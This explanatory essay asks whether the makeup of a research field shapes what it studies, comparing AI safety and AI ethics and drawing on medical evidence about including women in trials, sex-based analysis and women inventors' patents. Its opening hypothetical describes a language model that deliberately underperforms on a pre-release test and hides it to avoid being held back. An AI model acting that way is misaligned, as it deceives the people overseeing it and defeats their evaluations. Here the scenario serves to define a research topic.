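# The makeup of the AI safety research community and the failures it studies

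## What does it mean for a field's makeup to shape what it studies?

Researchers who try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) cannot study every way an AI system might go wrong, so they choose which failures to study. Two examples show how much these choices can differ.

Suppose first that a company is testing a new language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, before releasing it. The model deliberately answers badly, because a high score would lead the company to hold it back, and it hides that it is doing so. This would be scheming, which *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. "Covert" means that the system hides its activities, aims or abilities from the people overseeing it, and "misaligned" means that its goals differ from what its developers or deployers intend. The damage is small in a test,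 but the same behaviour could be catastrophic in a system that has military uses or helps run critical infrastructure.

Suppose a customer writes to a bank's chatbot, "my card be declining." In African American English, an uninflected *be* marks something habitual, so the customer means that the card keeps being declined. A model with a weaker grasp of this variety of English may read the sentence as a slip for "my card is declining" and look for a single refused payment. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) identifies customer service, content moderation and educational software as areas where such misreadings can restrict people's access to services or penalise them unfairly.

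Noticing scheming takes different knowledge from noticing the dialect failure. To detect scheming, a researcher might build a situation in which the model has something to gain by concealment, then compare its behaviour there with its behaviour elsewhere. To detect the dialect failure, a researcher needs samples of real conversation and somebody who knows the grammar; De Timmerman and colleagues had a trained linguist mark the grammatical features by hand. A field full of people with similar backgrounds may therefore find one sort of failure. A researcher who grew up hearing habitual *be*, for example, might quickly spot the chatbot's mistake. But background may also hardly matter, and researchers may study whatever their employers and funders will pay for.

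Each of these two failures is a *failure mode*, a particular way an AI system can go wrong or cause harm. The term covers failures of any severity, whether or not they have already happened outside a laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the heading "malfunctions" for both the fabrications and bad advice of current systems and the prospect of AI escaping all human control.

A *research agenda* is how a field divides its effort among questions, and a field sometimes writes its agenda down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which drew comments from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, groups its priorities under four headings: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in operation, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. The priorities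 include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and tests of safety across many languages. Such a document records what its signatories want the field to study. The field's actual agenda can be measured by its papers, its people or its money, but these measures can differ, since one expensive project at a company may use as much money as fifty university papers.

### Two fields and a disputed border

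Scheming and dialect failures are usually studied by different research communities. *AI safety* is research on aligning, understanding and securing highly capable AI systems. Aligning a system means getting it to act as people intend. *AI ethics* is research on the harms AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a machine far more intelligent than people could end humanity, and to the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned such worries into technical problems. They trace AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. When a system causes harm, an AI safety researcher often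 looks for a badly specified objective, while an AI ethics researcher looks for the historical inequities that the system encodes and spreads.

The two communities also have complaints about each other. One, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, is that attention to speculative extinction risks draws money and talent away from harms that people, disproportionately in marginalised communities, already suffer. The opposing complaint, the scoping argument, is that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may give an engineer nothing specific to build. Co-authorship is one measure of how much the two communities overlap, but no count can settle where the border between them should be.

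*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds no consensus on that in practice. It would count any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as AI safety, which would include the bank's chatbot. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) deliberately uses a narrower definition for its survey of published papers, because that definition determines which risks trigger action under AI companies' own safety policies. Governments also decide what counts as AI safety, and sometimes change their minds. When the United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said its work would range from "social harms like bias and misinformation" (quoted in The Independent) to the most extreme risks. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver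 Plan for Change* (2025), that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The minister responsible told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and which of them the public treats as experts. The boundaries also affect any answer to the question of whether a field's makeup shapes what it studies. If dialect failures count as ethics rather than safety by definition, then a finding that AI safety researchers neglect them is partly a result of that definition. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem in how they classify research on race, and add measures that do not depend on their classification. A wider definition may also change the field's makeup by including different people.

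### What composition covers

*Composition* is the mix of people in a research field, by gender, race, region, discipline, employer or worldview. A claim about composition is unclear unless it specifies which of these it concerns, since each could affect the research agenda in a different way. Gender, race and region affect what researchers have experienced and whose complaints they have heard. Discipline affects what they have learned to notice. For example, a linguist recognises habitual *be* as grammar, while someone else may take it for a typing error. Employer may determine what they have access to, because a company's staff can examine a model before its release and outsiders often cannot. Worldview includes beliefs about how soon AI will surpass people, or how much weight the interests of future generations deserve. Roytburg and Miller describe AI safety as heavily influenced by effective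 altruism, a movement that treats reducing the risk of human extinction as a long-term moral priority.

A laboratory can be mixed in one of these respects and uniform in others, with equal numbers of men and women who are all computer scientists from the same two universities. The historian of science Londa Schiebinger lists discipline, work experience, gender, ethnicity and nationality among the differences from which a research team may benefit. In *What Role Does Diversity Play in Successful Science?*, Schiebinger (2026) also warns that the relevant factors vary by culture, and that in Germany one would not ask about race as Americans understand it. This complicates head counts of an international field, since categories that make sense in California may make little sense in Berlin.

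### Researchers, subjects and surroundings

Arguments about diversity in science often fail to distinguish between the people who do the research, the people they study, and the people around the researchers while they work. In a trial of a heart drug, the cardiologists who design the trial are the researchers, and the patients who take the drug are the subjects. The people around the researchers are their students and nearby colleagues, who may never appear in the published paper.

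Any of the three can change while the others stay the same. A team of men can start enrolling women as patients. A department can hire women to run its trials and still enrol only men, or admit its first women students without hiring any women or changing its trials.

Medicine has evidence on each, so it is useful to look there before turning to AI. Some funders and governments have adopted *inclusion mandates*, rules that require researchers to include a group among the people or animals they study. These rules change the subjects but not the researchers. Women have entered medical research in growing numbers, which changes the researchers. The evidence on surroundings includes medicine but comes from universities as a whole. Between 1960 and 1990, 76 all-male American universities began to admit women. *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research* (Truffa and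 Wong, 2025) compares what academics at these universities published before and after the change.

Schiebinger instead distinguishes between the people on a team, the methods they use and the questions they ask. In Stanford News' *Gender diversity is linked to research diversity, Stanford historian says* (2018), she hypothesizes that changing the people changes the questions. But she also regards the analysis of sex and gender as a technical skill that anyone can learn. If so, a funder who wants more of this analysis could either recruit different people or require it from current researchers.

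Researchers, subjects and surroundings can be hard to separate in practice. De Timmerman and colleagues took their conversations from a public archive of interviews, and kept only those in which an African American interviewer already had a close relationship with the speaker. People may shift towards more standard English when a stranger or an outsider asks the questions. The interviewer was one of the researchers behind the archive and also, for the half hour or so of the conversation, part of the speaker's surroundings.

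### Composition effects, exposure effects and selection

The remaining terms are easier to define with an invented field of 100 members who each write one paper a year. Ninety are computer scientists, nine of whom write about dialect failures. The other ten are linguists, and five of them write about dialect failures.

Twenty computer scientists then retire, two of them dialect specialists, and the field hires twenty linguists, ten of whom work on dialect. After a year of eating lunch with the linguists, seven of the remaining computer scientists start working on dialect too.

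| | Computer scientists on dialect | Linguists on dialect | Dialect papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 14 |
| After the hiring | 7 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 22 |
| After seven people switch | 14 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 29 |

The rise from 14 to 22 is a *composition effect*, the part of a change in agenda that comes from people entering or leaving the field. The rise from 22 to 29 is an *exposure effect*, the part that comes from existing researchers changing topic because the people around them have changed. If the seven had instead switched because of a newspaper story about a chatbot, the table would look the same, but the exposure effect would be zero.

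Separating the two effects is simple here because the example follows every person by name, so to speak. Often an analyst has only group averages. Write *s* for a group's share of the field and *r* for the fraction of that group working on dialect; the field's dialect share is then

*s*(computer scientists) × *r*(computer scientists) + *s*(linguists) × *r*(linguists).

At the start this comes to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, and at the end to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29. To divide the increase of fifteen papers between hiring and changed habits, the analyst must choose which of the computer scientists' habits to assume when calculating the effect of hiring. With their old habits, hiring accounts for eight papers and the change of habits for seven. With their new habits, the twenty who retired would have written four dialect papers instead of two, so the split is six and nine. Both calculations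 are correct. Averages also cannot show whether computer scientists changed their minds or whether new computer scientists with other interests replaced them, which would be another change in composition.

A harder problem, which better bookkeeping does not solve, is explaining why half the linguists write about dialect. Their training may have taught them to hear what others miss, or they may have cared about dialect since school and joined this field because it had begun to offer jobs in the subject. The second explanation is *selection*: people enter a field because they already care about its topics, and their interest then looks like an effect of their background. The composition effect is eight papers under either explanation, but the two differ in what would happen if the field hired another twenty linguists by lottery. About ten of them would work on dialect if training explains the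 pattern, but perhaps two would if selection does, the same one in ten as among the computer scientists at the start.

A correlation between researchers' backgrounds and their topics does not show that background caused the choice. The causation may run the other way, since new questions might attract new participants, as Schiebinger told Stanford News. Broader social changes may also drive both. Her team acknowledged that the women's movement and the civil rights movement could account for new research directions that people credit to newcomers. Background may also affect topics indirectly, such as through where people work. If women in AI research worked mostly at universities, men worked mostly at companies, and only companies let their staff test unreleased models for scheming, women would publish less on scheming even if both groups were equally keen to study it.

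Even when background does cause the choice of topic, the researcher's own insight or preference may play no part in it. A supervisor might give the dialect project to the one Black student in the laboratory, assuming that her race makes her interested in it.

Statistical adjustment helps with some of this, for example by comparing women and men with the same employer and training. But few databases record researchers' early interests, and nobody can run the decisive experiment of randomly assigning people a gender or home country.

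The best substitute is a *natural experiment*, in which an event outside the researchers' control changes one factor for some of them but not others, so that an analyst can estimate the factor's effect by comparing the two groups. The admission of women to all-male universities comes close. Truffa and Wong argue from historical accounts that administrators admitted women largely because applications and student quality were falling, reasons unrelated to what the professors wanted to study. The universities also switched in different years, so an analyst can use those that had not yet switched to estimate how the general change in attitudes was affecting research anyway. A funder's new rule can allow a similar comparison if it applies to some studies and not others.

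## What changed in medicine when studies had to include women?

For sixteen years, American regulators advised drug companies to keep most women out of early trials, then reversed the advice. Later rules required government-funded research to include women and, eventually, to consider female animals. These rules offer some evidence of what changing research subjects can do by itself.

### From exclusion to inclusion

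The exclusion of women from studies began as a protective measure. In the 1960s, evidence from Europe that thalidomide deformed fetuses stopped the drug's approval in the United States. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale there, the evidence also made people afraid to enrol women who might become pregnant.

Companies usually test a drug on people in three phases. Phase I checks safety and how the body handles the drug, phase II looks for a benefit in a few hundred patients, and phase III does so in several thousand. In 1977 the FDA advised companies to exclude women "of childbearing potential" from phase I and early phase II. The category covered women up to about age 50, as Michelman and Msall explain in *Sex, Drugs, and R&D* (2022). Companies usually left older people out of early trials to save money, so few older women took part either.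 As a result, companies ran nearly all early trials on men.

The FDA changed its old policy in *Women in Clinical Trials of New Drugs* (1993). The agency told companies that it expected women to take part in trials in appropriate numbers, and that applications for new drugs should include analyses capable of finding differences between the sexes.

In the same year Congress passed the NIH Revitalization Act, which governs research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH had had a policy of including women since 1986, and the Act made it law and expanded it. According to *Strategies and methods to study female-specific cardiovascular health and disease*, the Act required clinical studies to include women and members of minorities, ruled out cost as a reason to exclude them, and required NIH to support efforts to recruit and keep them.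 It also required an assessment of whether outcomes differed by sex and by race or ethnicity.

That last requirement was less strict in practice than it sounds. NIH told researchers running phase III trials to consider whether an analysis by sex was needed. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, later found that NIH kept no summary figures on whether researchers planned or carried out such analyses. NIH officials said they relied on peer reviewers and on the staff overseeing each grant, but those staff had no required place to record what they learned.

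In 2016 NIH extended its attention to laboratory animals with a policy on "sex as a biological variable". Woitowich, Beery and Woodruff (2020) say in *A 10-year follow-up study of sex inclusion in the biological sciences* that the policy is intended to ensure equal representation of males and females in vertebrate studies unless researchers can justify using one sex. They add that it does not require researchers to use enough animals to detect a sex difference or to analyse the data by sex. Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney (2021) interpret the policy more strictly in *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, treating reporting data by sex as part of compliance.

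The 2016 policy seems to have survived the change of government in 2025, since the Society for Women's Health Research (SWHR, 2026) described it in February 2026 as an NIH requirement. Recent complaints are more about the pace of progress. In Clinical Research News' *An Expert's Insight on Women's Health Research Facing Setbacks* (2025), Nisha Perez, a pharmacologist at a drug company, says that in her opinion progress has stalled and recent federal actions may be widening old gaps in knowledge. Most trials still exclude pregnant women. PharmaVoice cites World Health Organization figures showing that only 4% of trials in the past ten years allowed them to enrol. The FDA has released draft guidance on how companies could include them.

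### What the exclusion did to drug development

Michelman and Msall studied how the 1977 guidance affected the supply of new medicines. In their model, a company runs a small early trial to decide whether to pay for a large one. A small trial on men is less informative about a disease that mostly affects women, so the company can either run extra early trials or start the large trial with less certainty. Either choice raises the expected cost of drugs for these diseases, so the model predicts fewer such drugs.

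To use invented numbers, suppose a company has 100 compounds for a disease that mostly affects women, and 50 of them would work. If early trials in women classify 90% of the compounds correctly, the company takes 45 good compounds and 5 bad ones into large, expensive trials. If early trials in men classify only 70% correctly, it takes 35 good ones and 15 bad ones. The company pays for 50 large trials in both cases, but gets ten fewer medicines when the early trials are in men.

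To test the prediction, Michelman and Msall treated the guidance as a natural experiment. They compared drug patents with biomedical patents on things other than drugs, such as a new surgical instrument, which the guidance did not cover. Write *F* for the share of patents with a female focus. In its simplest form, a comparison of this kind is

(*F*(drugs, after 1993) − *F*(drugs, before)) − (*F*(non-drugs, after 1993) − *F*(non-drugs, before)).

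Comparing drug patents with non-drug patents cancels out a general rise in interest in women's health, assuming the rise would have increased both shares equally. That assumption is harder to defend for 1993, because the FDA dropped its old advice and announced new expectations about women at the same time. Like the old advice, the new expectations applied to drugs and not to surgical instruments, so the comparison can't easily separate the effects of the two changes.

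In 2022 Michelman and Msall estimated that the guidance had caused a 14% gap in drug innovation between the sexes. Their current abstract, which Michelman has posted online, reports that removing the guidance raised the share of drug patents with a female focus by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. That is a relative increase of 38% to 51%, which implies a starting share of about 4%. Their estimates also imply that, without the guidance, 200 to 268 more female-focused drug candidates would have entered development during the years it was in force, and 17 to 58 of them would have reached the market.

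A patent does not always lead to a medicine, though. In *The Effect of Insurance on Disparities in Trial Enrollment*, Kao and Oostrom (2023) point out that Michelman and Msall found no effect on the number of female-focused clinical trials and had no data on whom each trial would admit. Kao and Oostrom studied a different change, made in 2000, when Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying the routine costs of patients who joined trials. The number of trials of diseases common among the elderly then rose by 17% relative to other diseases, and for the affected diseases, the number of trials with entry criteria aimed at older people rose by 27%. Kao and Oostrom suggest that financial incentives may influence companies more than regulatory guidance does.

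The two studies are more similar than that suggests, because the guidance in Michelman and Msall's model also works through money, by making some drugs more expensive to develop. The number of projects on women's diseases can rise without anyone at a drug company becoming more curious about them. A different set of study subjects can change the research agenda by making some questions cheaper to answer.

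### The sleeping pill

A count of female-focused patents would miss what went wrong with zolpidem, a sleeping pill sold as Ambien, because the drug is for both men and women. *Do Female Researchers Increase Female Enrollment in Clinical Trials?* (Gupta, 2022) reports that the FDA approved it in 1992 based on a trial in which 37% of the participants were women, and that in 2013 the agency halved the recommended dose for women, whose bodies clear the drug more slowly. DIA Global Forum's *Invisible in Evidence* reports that eight hours after taking it, 15% of women still had enough in their blood to impair them, compared with 3% of men.

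Millions of women took the higher dose in the intervening two decades, and Gupta cites FDA material linking it to more than 700 traffic accidents. This link does not show how many of the crashes a lower dose would have prevented, since some people will crash on any dose or none. The difference in blood levels is stronger evidence than the accident count.

Gupta uses Ambien to argue for enrolling more women, but it is at least as good an argument for studying the women already enrolled. More than a third of the participants in the approval trial were women, and measuring their blood levels the next morning, separately from the men's, might well have revealed the problem in 1992. The problem may also have been missed earlier, in phase I, where companies learn how quickly the body clears a drug, because the 1977 guidance was still in force.

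### More women, but how much more analysis?

Gupta cites a review of trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 1994 to 1999, which found no improvement in the balance of the sexes after the 1993 Act passed. In Gupta's own data, women's share of trial participants rose from 40% in 2003 to 50% in 2018. About two-thirds of the trials that lead to an FDA approval now enrol women at or above their share of the disease burden, according to Clinical Research News' *Making Sense of Sex in Clinical Trials* (2025). But Sophie Zaaijer, the scientist interviewed in the article, says progress has levelled off since 2015.

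Stacie Geller and colleagues have repeatedly audited how clinical trials include women and report results by sex. *Inclusion, analysis, and reporting of sex and race/ethnicity in clinical trials* (2011) covered 86 federally funded randomised trials that began in 1994 or later and were published in nine prominent journals in 2009. Among the 56 that enrolled both sexes, the median share of women was 37%, the same as in the Ambien trial, and three-quarters of the trials reported no outcome separately for women and men. These figures had not changed significantly since the team's 2004 audit. *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* (Geller, Koch and colleagues, 2018) reports a later audit of 142 NIH-funded trials published in 2015.

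The best before-and-after figures come from biology, where much of the work is on animals. Annaliese Beery and Irving Zucker had read 841 articles from 2009 and recorded the sex of the subjects. Woitowich and colleagues, with Beery now on the team, did the same for 720 articles from 2019, in 34 of the same journals and nine of the same disciplines. The share that used both sexes rose from 28% to 49%. Neuroscience changed most, from 29% to 63%. (The authors write in their abstract that all nine disciplines improved significantly, but their results show significant rises in six and a slight fall in pharmacology.)

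Among articles that used both sexes, 50% analysed the data by sex in 2009 and 42% in 2019, a drop that could be due to chance. The share changed significantly in only one of the nine disciplines, pharmacology, where it rose from 19% to 48% even though inclusion of both sexes did not rise.

The share of all articles with an analysis by sex rose from about 14% to about 21%. People often cite this study as evidence that inclusion did nothing for analysis, but that is too pessimistic. The 50% and the 42% are shares of only the articles that studied both sexes, and that group had grown. Researchers who studied both sexes were no more likely than before to look for a difference, but more of them looked because more of them studied both.

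It is unclear whether the 2016 policy caused the rise. Woitowich and colleagues sampled journals, not NIH grants, so some of the articles came from researchers the policy did not apply to. Other pressures over those ten years, such as journals' reporting guidelines, could also have contributed. According to its title, one neuroscience study they cite found that sex bias varied with the research model and the journal but not with NIH funding.

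Northwestern University's *Fewer than half of NIH-funded studies break down findings by sex* describes a newer audit that looked only at NIH's own grants. Woitowich and other colleagues examined one publication from each of 574 grants of NIH's most common type, covering 2017 to 2024. They found that 61% of the studies considered sex as a biological variable. Of those, 44% analysed or reported their results by sex. The university presents the 61% as an increase from 49% in 2019. But 49% is also the journal audit's figure, and that audit drew its sample differently, so the two numbers may not measure a trend.

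In *The male default prevails in biomedical research*, Swift-Gallant, Galea and Cahill (2026) reviewed all 513 research articles that *Nature* published in 2025 on humans, other vertebrates or cell lines. Most included both sexes, but only 38 investigated sex in any of their analyses.

| Audit | Included or considered both sexes | Of those, analysed by sex | Analysed by sex, as a share of all papers |
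|---|---|---|---|
| Beery and Zucker, articles from 2009 | 28% | 50% | about 14% |
| Woitowich and colleagues, articles from 2019 | 49% | 42% | about 21% |
| Northwestern University, grants' papers from 2017 to 2024 | 61% | 44% | about 27% |
| Swift-Gallant and colleagues, *Nature* articles from 2025 | 63% | 12% | 7% |

Swift-Gallant and colleagues used a stricter test, so the last row does not show a collapse in 2025. Woitowich and colleagues counted an article as having an analysis by sex even if it merely adjusted for sex in its statistics, but Swift-Gallant and colleagues did not. Some of the same researchers had earlier used a similarly strict test and found about 5% for neuroscience and psychiatry in 2019.

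Among the single-sex studies that Woitowich and colleagues reviewed, 46 articles in *Nature* used only females and 54 used only males. Of the female-only articles, 22 were about conditions that only females have, such as ovarian disorders. Only six of the male-only articles were about male conditions, and the other 48 dealt with subjects that affect both sexes, such as ageing or liver disease. One team used male rodents because kidney disease is more severe in males and they wanted the strongest effect they could get. Some researchers wrote that female hormones would add noise, a belief Woitowich and colleagues call erroneous. Others wrote that they had not looked for a sex difference because they did not expect one.

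### Badly tested differences

More analysis by sex is an improvement only if researchers do it properly, and many do not. Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney checked the statistics in 147 of the 2019 articles that Woitowich and colleagues had counted as analysing data by sex. In 53 of them, the authors claimed that males and females responded differently to a treatment or other factor, but only 16 of those 53 articles presented the evidence needed to support the claim.

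The correct way to find out whether a drug affects women and men differently is to test the difference between the two effects, which statisticians call an interaction. The usual mistake is to infer a difference because the result is significant in one sex but not in the other. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 6 points in women and 5 points in men, and each estimate has a standard error of 2.9 points. The result for women is statistically significant by the conventional test (*p* = 0.04), and the result for men narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.08). But the two effects differ by only 1 point, and the standard error of that difference is 4.1 points, so these data give no sign that the sexes respond differently. Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney found 24 articles that compared a significant result in one sex with a non-significant result in the other without testing the difference.

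A rule that pushes untrained researchers to compare the sexes could lead journals to publish many differences that do not exist. Of the articles that drew a conclusion about sex-specific effects without an interaction test, 88% concluded that there was a difference. Such false claims could also cause harm, for example if doctors withheld a drug from men because of them.

Defenders of the policy can reasonably reply that NIH does not require researchers to compare the sexes, so it did not ask for bad comparisons. Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney also found the opposite mistake. Of the 54 articles that pooled males and females for some analysis, nearly half had not checked for a difference first, and 17% had found a significant one and pooled anyway. They propose better training rather than dropping the policy. They did not examine articles from before 2016, so they cannot say whether the policy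 made these errors more common. It may only have given researchers who already mishandled statistical interactions another opportunity to do so.

### Including a group and asking about it

Even researchers who know the right test may have good reason not to rely on it, because a trial just large enough to establish that a drug works is usually too small to establish that it works better in one sex. If half the patients are women, the estimated effect in each sex has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two has four times the variance. Measuring that difference as precisely as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many patients. Few funders will pay for that just in case the sexes respond differently. Sex is also only one way of dividing patients. Berlin and Ellenberg (2009), in *Inclusion of women in clinical trials*, think the broader issue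 is the biological factors, possibly genetic, that change how a treatment works in a particular person.

Lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2023, is a recent case. Its main trial enrolled both sexes and reported that the drug slowed cognitive decline by 27%. Swift-Gallant and colleagues point to a later analysis that put the slowing at 43% in men, which was statistically significant, and 12% in women. Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney warn against relying on this sort of comparison alone. However, the researchers who did the later analysis went beyond it and concluded that the difference is probably real. If they are right, including women in the trial made it possible to detect a difference that the overall result did not show.

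An inclusion mandate can ensure that data on women exist, but it does much less to make researchers examine them. Even before the mandates, a 1992 report to Congress found that most trials with enough women did not report differences by sex. A stricter rule could also require that analysis. Since 2022, four of *Nature*'s sister journals have required researchers to provide data broken down by sex, although *Nature* itself has not. But such a rule covers only the questions its writers thought of, and no inclusion rule would have prompted a researcher to check how drowsy women were at eight in the morning.

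Researchers' gender may therefore matter too. In the Northwestern audit, studies with women as both first and last author, usually the person who did most of the work and the head of the laboratory, were more than twice as likely to analyse their results by sex. Some of that gap may reflect which fields women work in, because practice varies widely between disciplines. In Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney's sample, 93% of the endocrinology articles compared the sexes, but only 33% of the neuroscience articles did. Larger studies of researchers' gender, including Gupta's, can compare people working on the same disease.

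## Do women in medicine study different problems?

Women in medical research are somewhat more likely than men to work on women's health, and to report or analyse their results by sex. Studies of published papers, patents and clinical trials have all found this pattern, and in each, more than half of the difference remains after the analysts allow for the diseases women and men work on. But the differences are often small in absolute terms, and none of these studies can show that the researchers' gender caused them.

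### Papers that consider sex

Nielsen, Andersen, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *One and a half million medical papers reveal a link between author*, asked whether women are more likely to write papers that analyse sex or gender. They started with 1,542,690 papers about diseases and used commercial software to guess each author's gender from first name and country. They found the papers with a sex or gender analysis using GenderMed, a database whose curators combine text-mining with checks by hand.

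Only 3,394 of the papers qualified, about 0.2%. Woitowich and colleagues found an analysis by sex in about a fifth of biology articles, so GenderMed's standard must be much narrower. It excludes, for example, papers that merely state that they found no gender differences. The study therefore measures who writes papers with substantive findings on sex differences, rather than who includes sex somewhere in the statistics.

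The team's simplest model implies that about 17 in 10,000 papers with a man as first author qualified, compared with about 32 in 10,000 with a woman, an odds ratio of 1.91. (For events this rare, the odds ratio is nearly the same as the ratio of the two rates.) Some of the gap arises because women are more common in certain specialties and countries, and among people who study certain diseases. To allow for this, Nielsen and colleagues added to the model the average share of women among authors in each of these groups. The odds ratio for first authors then fell to 1.66. It was 1.56 for last authors and 3.14 for all-female teams compared with all-male teams.

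In *Factors affecting sex-related reporting*, Sugimoto, Ahn and colleagues (2019) checked only whether papers reported the sex of their subjects. They inferred this from the subject headings the US National Library of Medicine had assigned to each paper. They collected 11.5 million papers from 1980 to 2016, but their main comparison of women and men uses about 2 million because their source recorded authors' first names only from 2008.

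Of papers whose first and last authors were both women, 60% had such a heading, compared with 55% for two men and 55% for mixed pairs. After adjustment for disease, specialty, country, year and number of authors, the odds ratio for two women compared with two men was 1.26. Team size had a much stronger association, with an odds ratio of 1.96 for each doubling of the number of authors. Sugimoto and colleagues checked a sample by hand and concluded that the headings show whether a paper reported sex, but not whether anybody analysed it.

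They did find that women were more likely to report studying females or both sexes. This is closer to a difference in research agenda, because it concerns which subjects the researchers studied as well as how carefully they described them.

### What women patent

Patents show more directly which problems people try to solve. *Who do we invent for?* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2021) analysed the text of American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 and found that all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health.

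There were too many patents to read (441,000), so they used the software that the National Library of Medicine uses to index medical papers. It suggests subject headings for a text and gives each one a score. An earlier draft, *Female Inventors and Inventions* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2019), explains the procedure. They gave the software the first 2,500 characters of each patent's title, abstract and summary, kept at most 25 headings, and counted the patent as female-focused if one of them was "Female", which covers female organs, diseases and physiology. They discarded low-scoring suggestions because many were wrong. For example, the software often suggested endometriosis for texts containing words that began with "endo-".

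In the draft, patents with at least one woman on the team were 2.5 percentage points more likely to get the "Female" heading but only 0.4 points more likely to get the "Male" one. If the first difference arose simply because women do more work in which sex matters at all, such as work closer to patients, their patents should also have gotten the "Male" heading noticeably more often.

The comparison also has to be between people in the same field. Women were the first-named inventors on about 13% of drug patents but only 6.5% of patents for surgery and instruments, where female-focused patents were more common (17%, compared with 10.5% for drugs). When all the patents are combined, women therefore seem to invent less for women than men do, even though they invent more for women in both drugs and surgery.

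Women might move into breast cancer research while the men who would have done it move to something else, leaving the overall agenda unchanged. Or women might notice how a disease that both sexes get affects women, such as when diabetes develops during pregnancy. To tell these apart, Koning and colleagues compared patents within increasingly narrow groups of diseases, ending with 1,571 categories that separate even atrial fibrillation from atrial flutter, two disorders of heart rhythm. The gap between women-led and all-male teams shrank from 5.3 points to 3.8, so choice of disease explains less than a third of it.

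This comparison within diseases is in one way too strict for studying research agendas. If women enter medicine and open up research on a neglected disease, the agenda has changed, but the comparison misses that change. In The Conversation, Koning gives the example of Linda Griffith, an MIT bioengineer known for growing a human ear on a mouse. Endometriosis has affected her own life, and she now studies its biology. A comparison within diseases would measure only how her work differs from that of other endometriosis researchers.

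### The missing inventions

Koning also reports in The Conversation that if women and men had been equally represented among inventors from 1976 to 2010, there would have been about 6,500 (12%) more female-focused inventions.

A rough calculation shows how a 35% gap can lead to a number of that size. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patents by men are female-focused and 135 of every 1,000 by women, and that women do an eighth of the inventing. The overall rate is then about 104 per 1,000. If women did half of the inventing, the rate would be 117.5, about 13% higher.

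This kind of estimate assumes that the missing women would have chosen the same topics as the women who did become inventors. That is doubtful for the early years, when women had to overcome considerable discrimination to appear on a patent, and those who did may have been unusual. In the 2019 draft, the gap between women-led and all-male teams was widest in 1976–1985, at 5.1 points, and ranged from 2.8 to 4 points afterwards. The estimate also assumes that men would have kept to their own topics as women arrived, and that gender caused the 35% gap. Like the patents that Michelman and Msall counted, these patents did not necessarily lead to treatments.

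In the draft, Koning and colleagues also credit women with nearly half of the actual rise in female-focused patents, from about 9.5% of the total in the late 1970s to about 13.5% in 2010. That looks too high. Over the same period, the share of patents with at least one woman on the team rose from 12% to 35%. Those patents were 2.5 percentage points more likely than others to be female-focused, so the direct composition effect is 23% of 2.5 points, or about 0.6 of the 4 points. Koning and colleagues get 1.9 points because they multiply a rise in percentage points by an elasticity, which applies to percentage changes. Most of the growth must have come from elsewhere. One possible source is men paying more attention to women's health, some of them perhaps because of their new colleagues.

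### Who leads the team

Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2020), in *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention*, compared whole research areas instead of single patents. When women's share of the inventors in an area rose by 10 percentage points, the share of female-focused patents rose by 1.2 points. This held only for teams that women led; areas with more women in supporting roles did not produce more female-focused inventions.

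This appears to conflict with the 2019 draft, which found that a single patent was 1.8 points more likely to be female-focused with a woman in a supporting role, and 3.4 points more likely with a woman in the lead. Both findings can be true if the supporting women joined projects that would have gone ahead anyway. A woman who joins someone else's ovarian cancer project adds her name to a female-focused patent but doesn't increase the number of such patents.

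The figure of 1.2 points is surprisingly large. If one inventor in ten changed from a man to a woman and nothing else changed, a 35% gap on a base rate of about 13% would add less than half a point. Perhaps women who lead teams also influence what their colleagues work on (an exposure effect). Or growing interest in women's health might bring both women leaders and female-focused projects into an area. The draft used different controls and had a figure of about half a point, which can be explained without either effect.

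If leadership matters this much, a head count can be misleading. Two research institutes could each have a staff that is 40% women, with women leading 40% of the projects at one and 5% at the other. Their head counts would be the same, but on the patent evidence only the first should have a noticeably different agenda. An increase in women's share of a field might also take a decade or more to affect its topics if most of the newcomers start in junior jobs.

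The evidence on leadership is weaker outside patents, and even in patents the lead inventor is only the first one listed. In Nielsen and colleagues' models of papers, the first author's gender predicted a sex or gender analysis at least as well as the gender of the last author, who usually heads the laboratory. Junior researchers at universities may have more say over their topics than junior inventors at companies. Women also tend to publish with women, which makes it hard to separate the first author's influence from the last author's. *Large language model-based evaluation of the impact of gender in medical research* (2026), a dataset of papers from 2015 to 2025, shows authors clustering by gender in every medical specialty it includes.

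### Women who run clinical trials

The principal investigator leads a clinical trial, designing it, hiring its staff and deciding who may take part. Gupta tested whether trials with more women in this role enrol more women as patients. The analysis has 56,915 observations from the American trial registry and published articles. A trial that covers three diseases counts as three observations, so there are fewer trials than observations.

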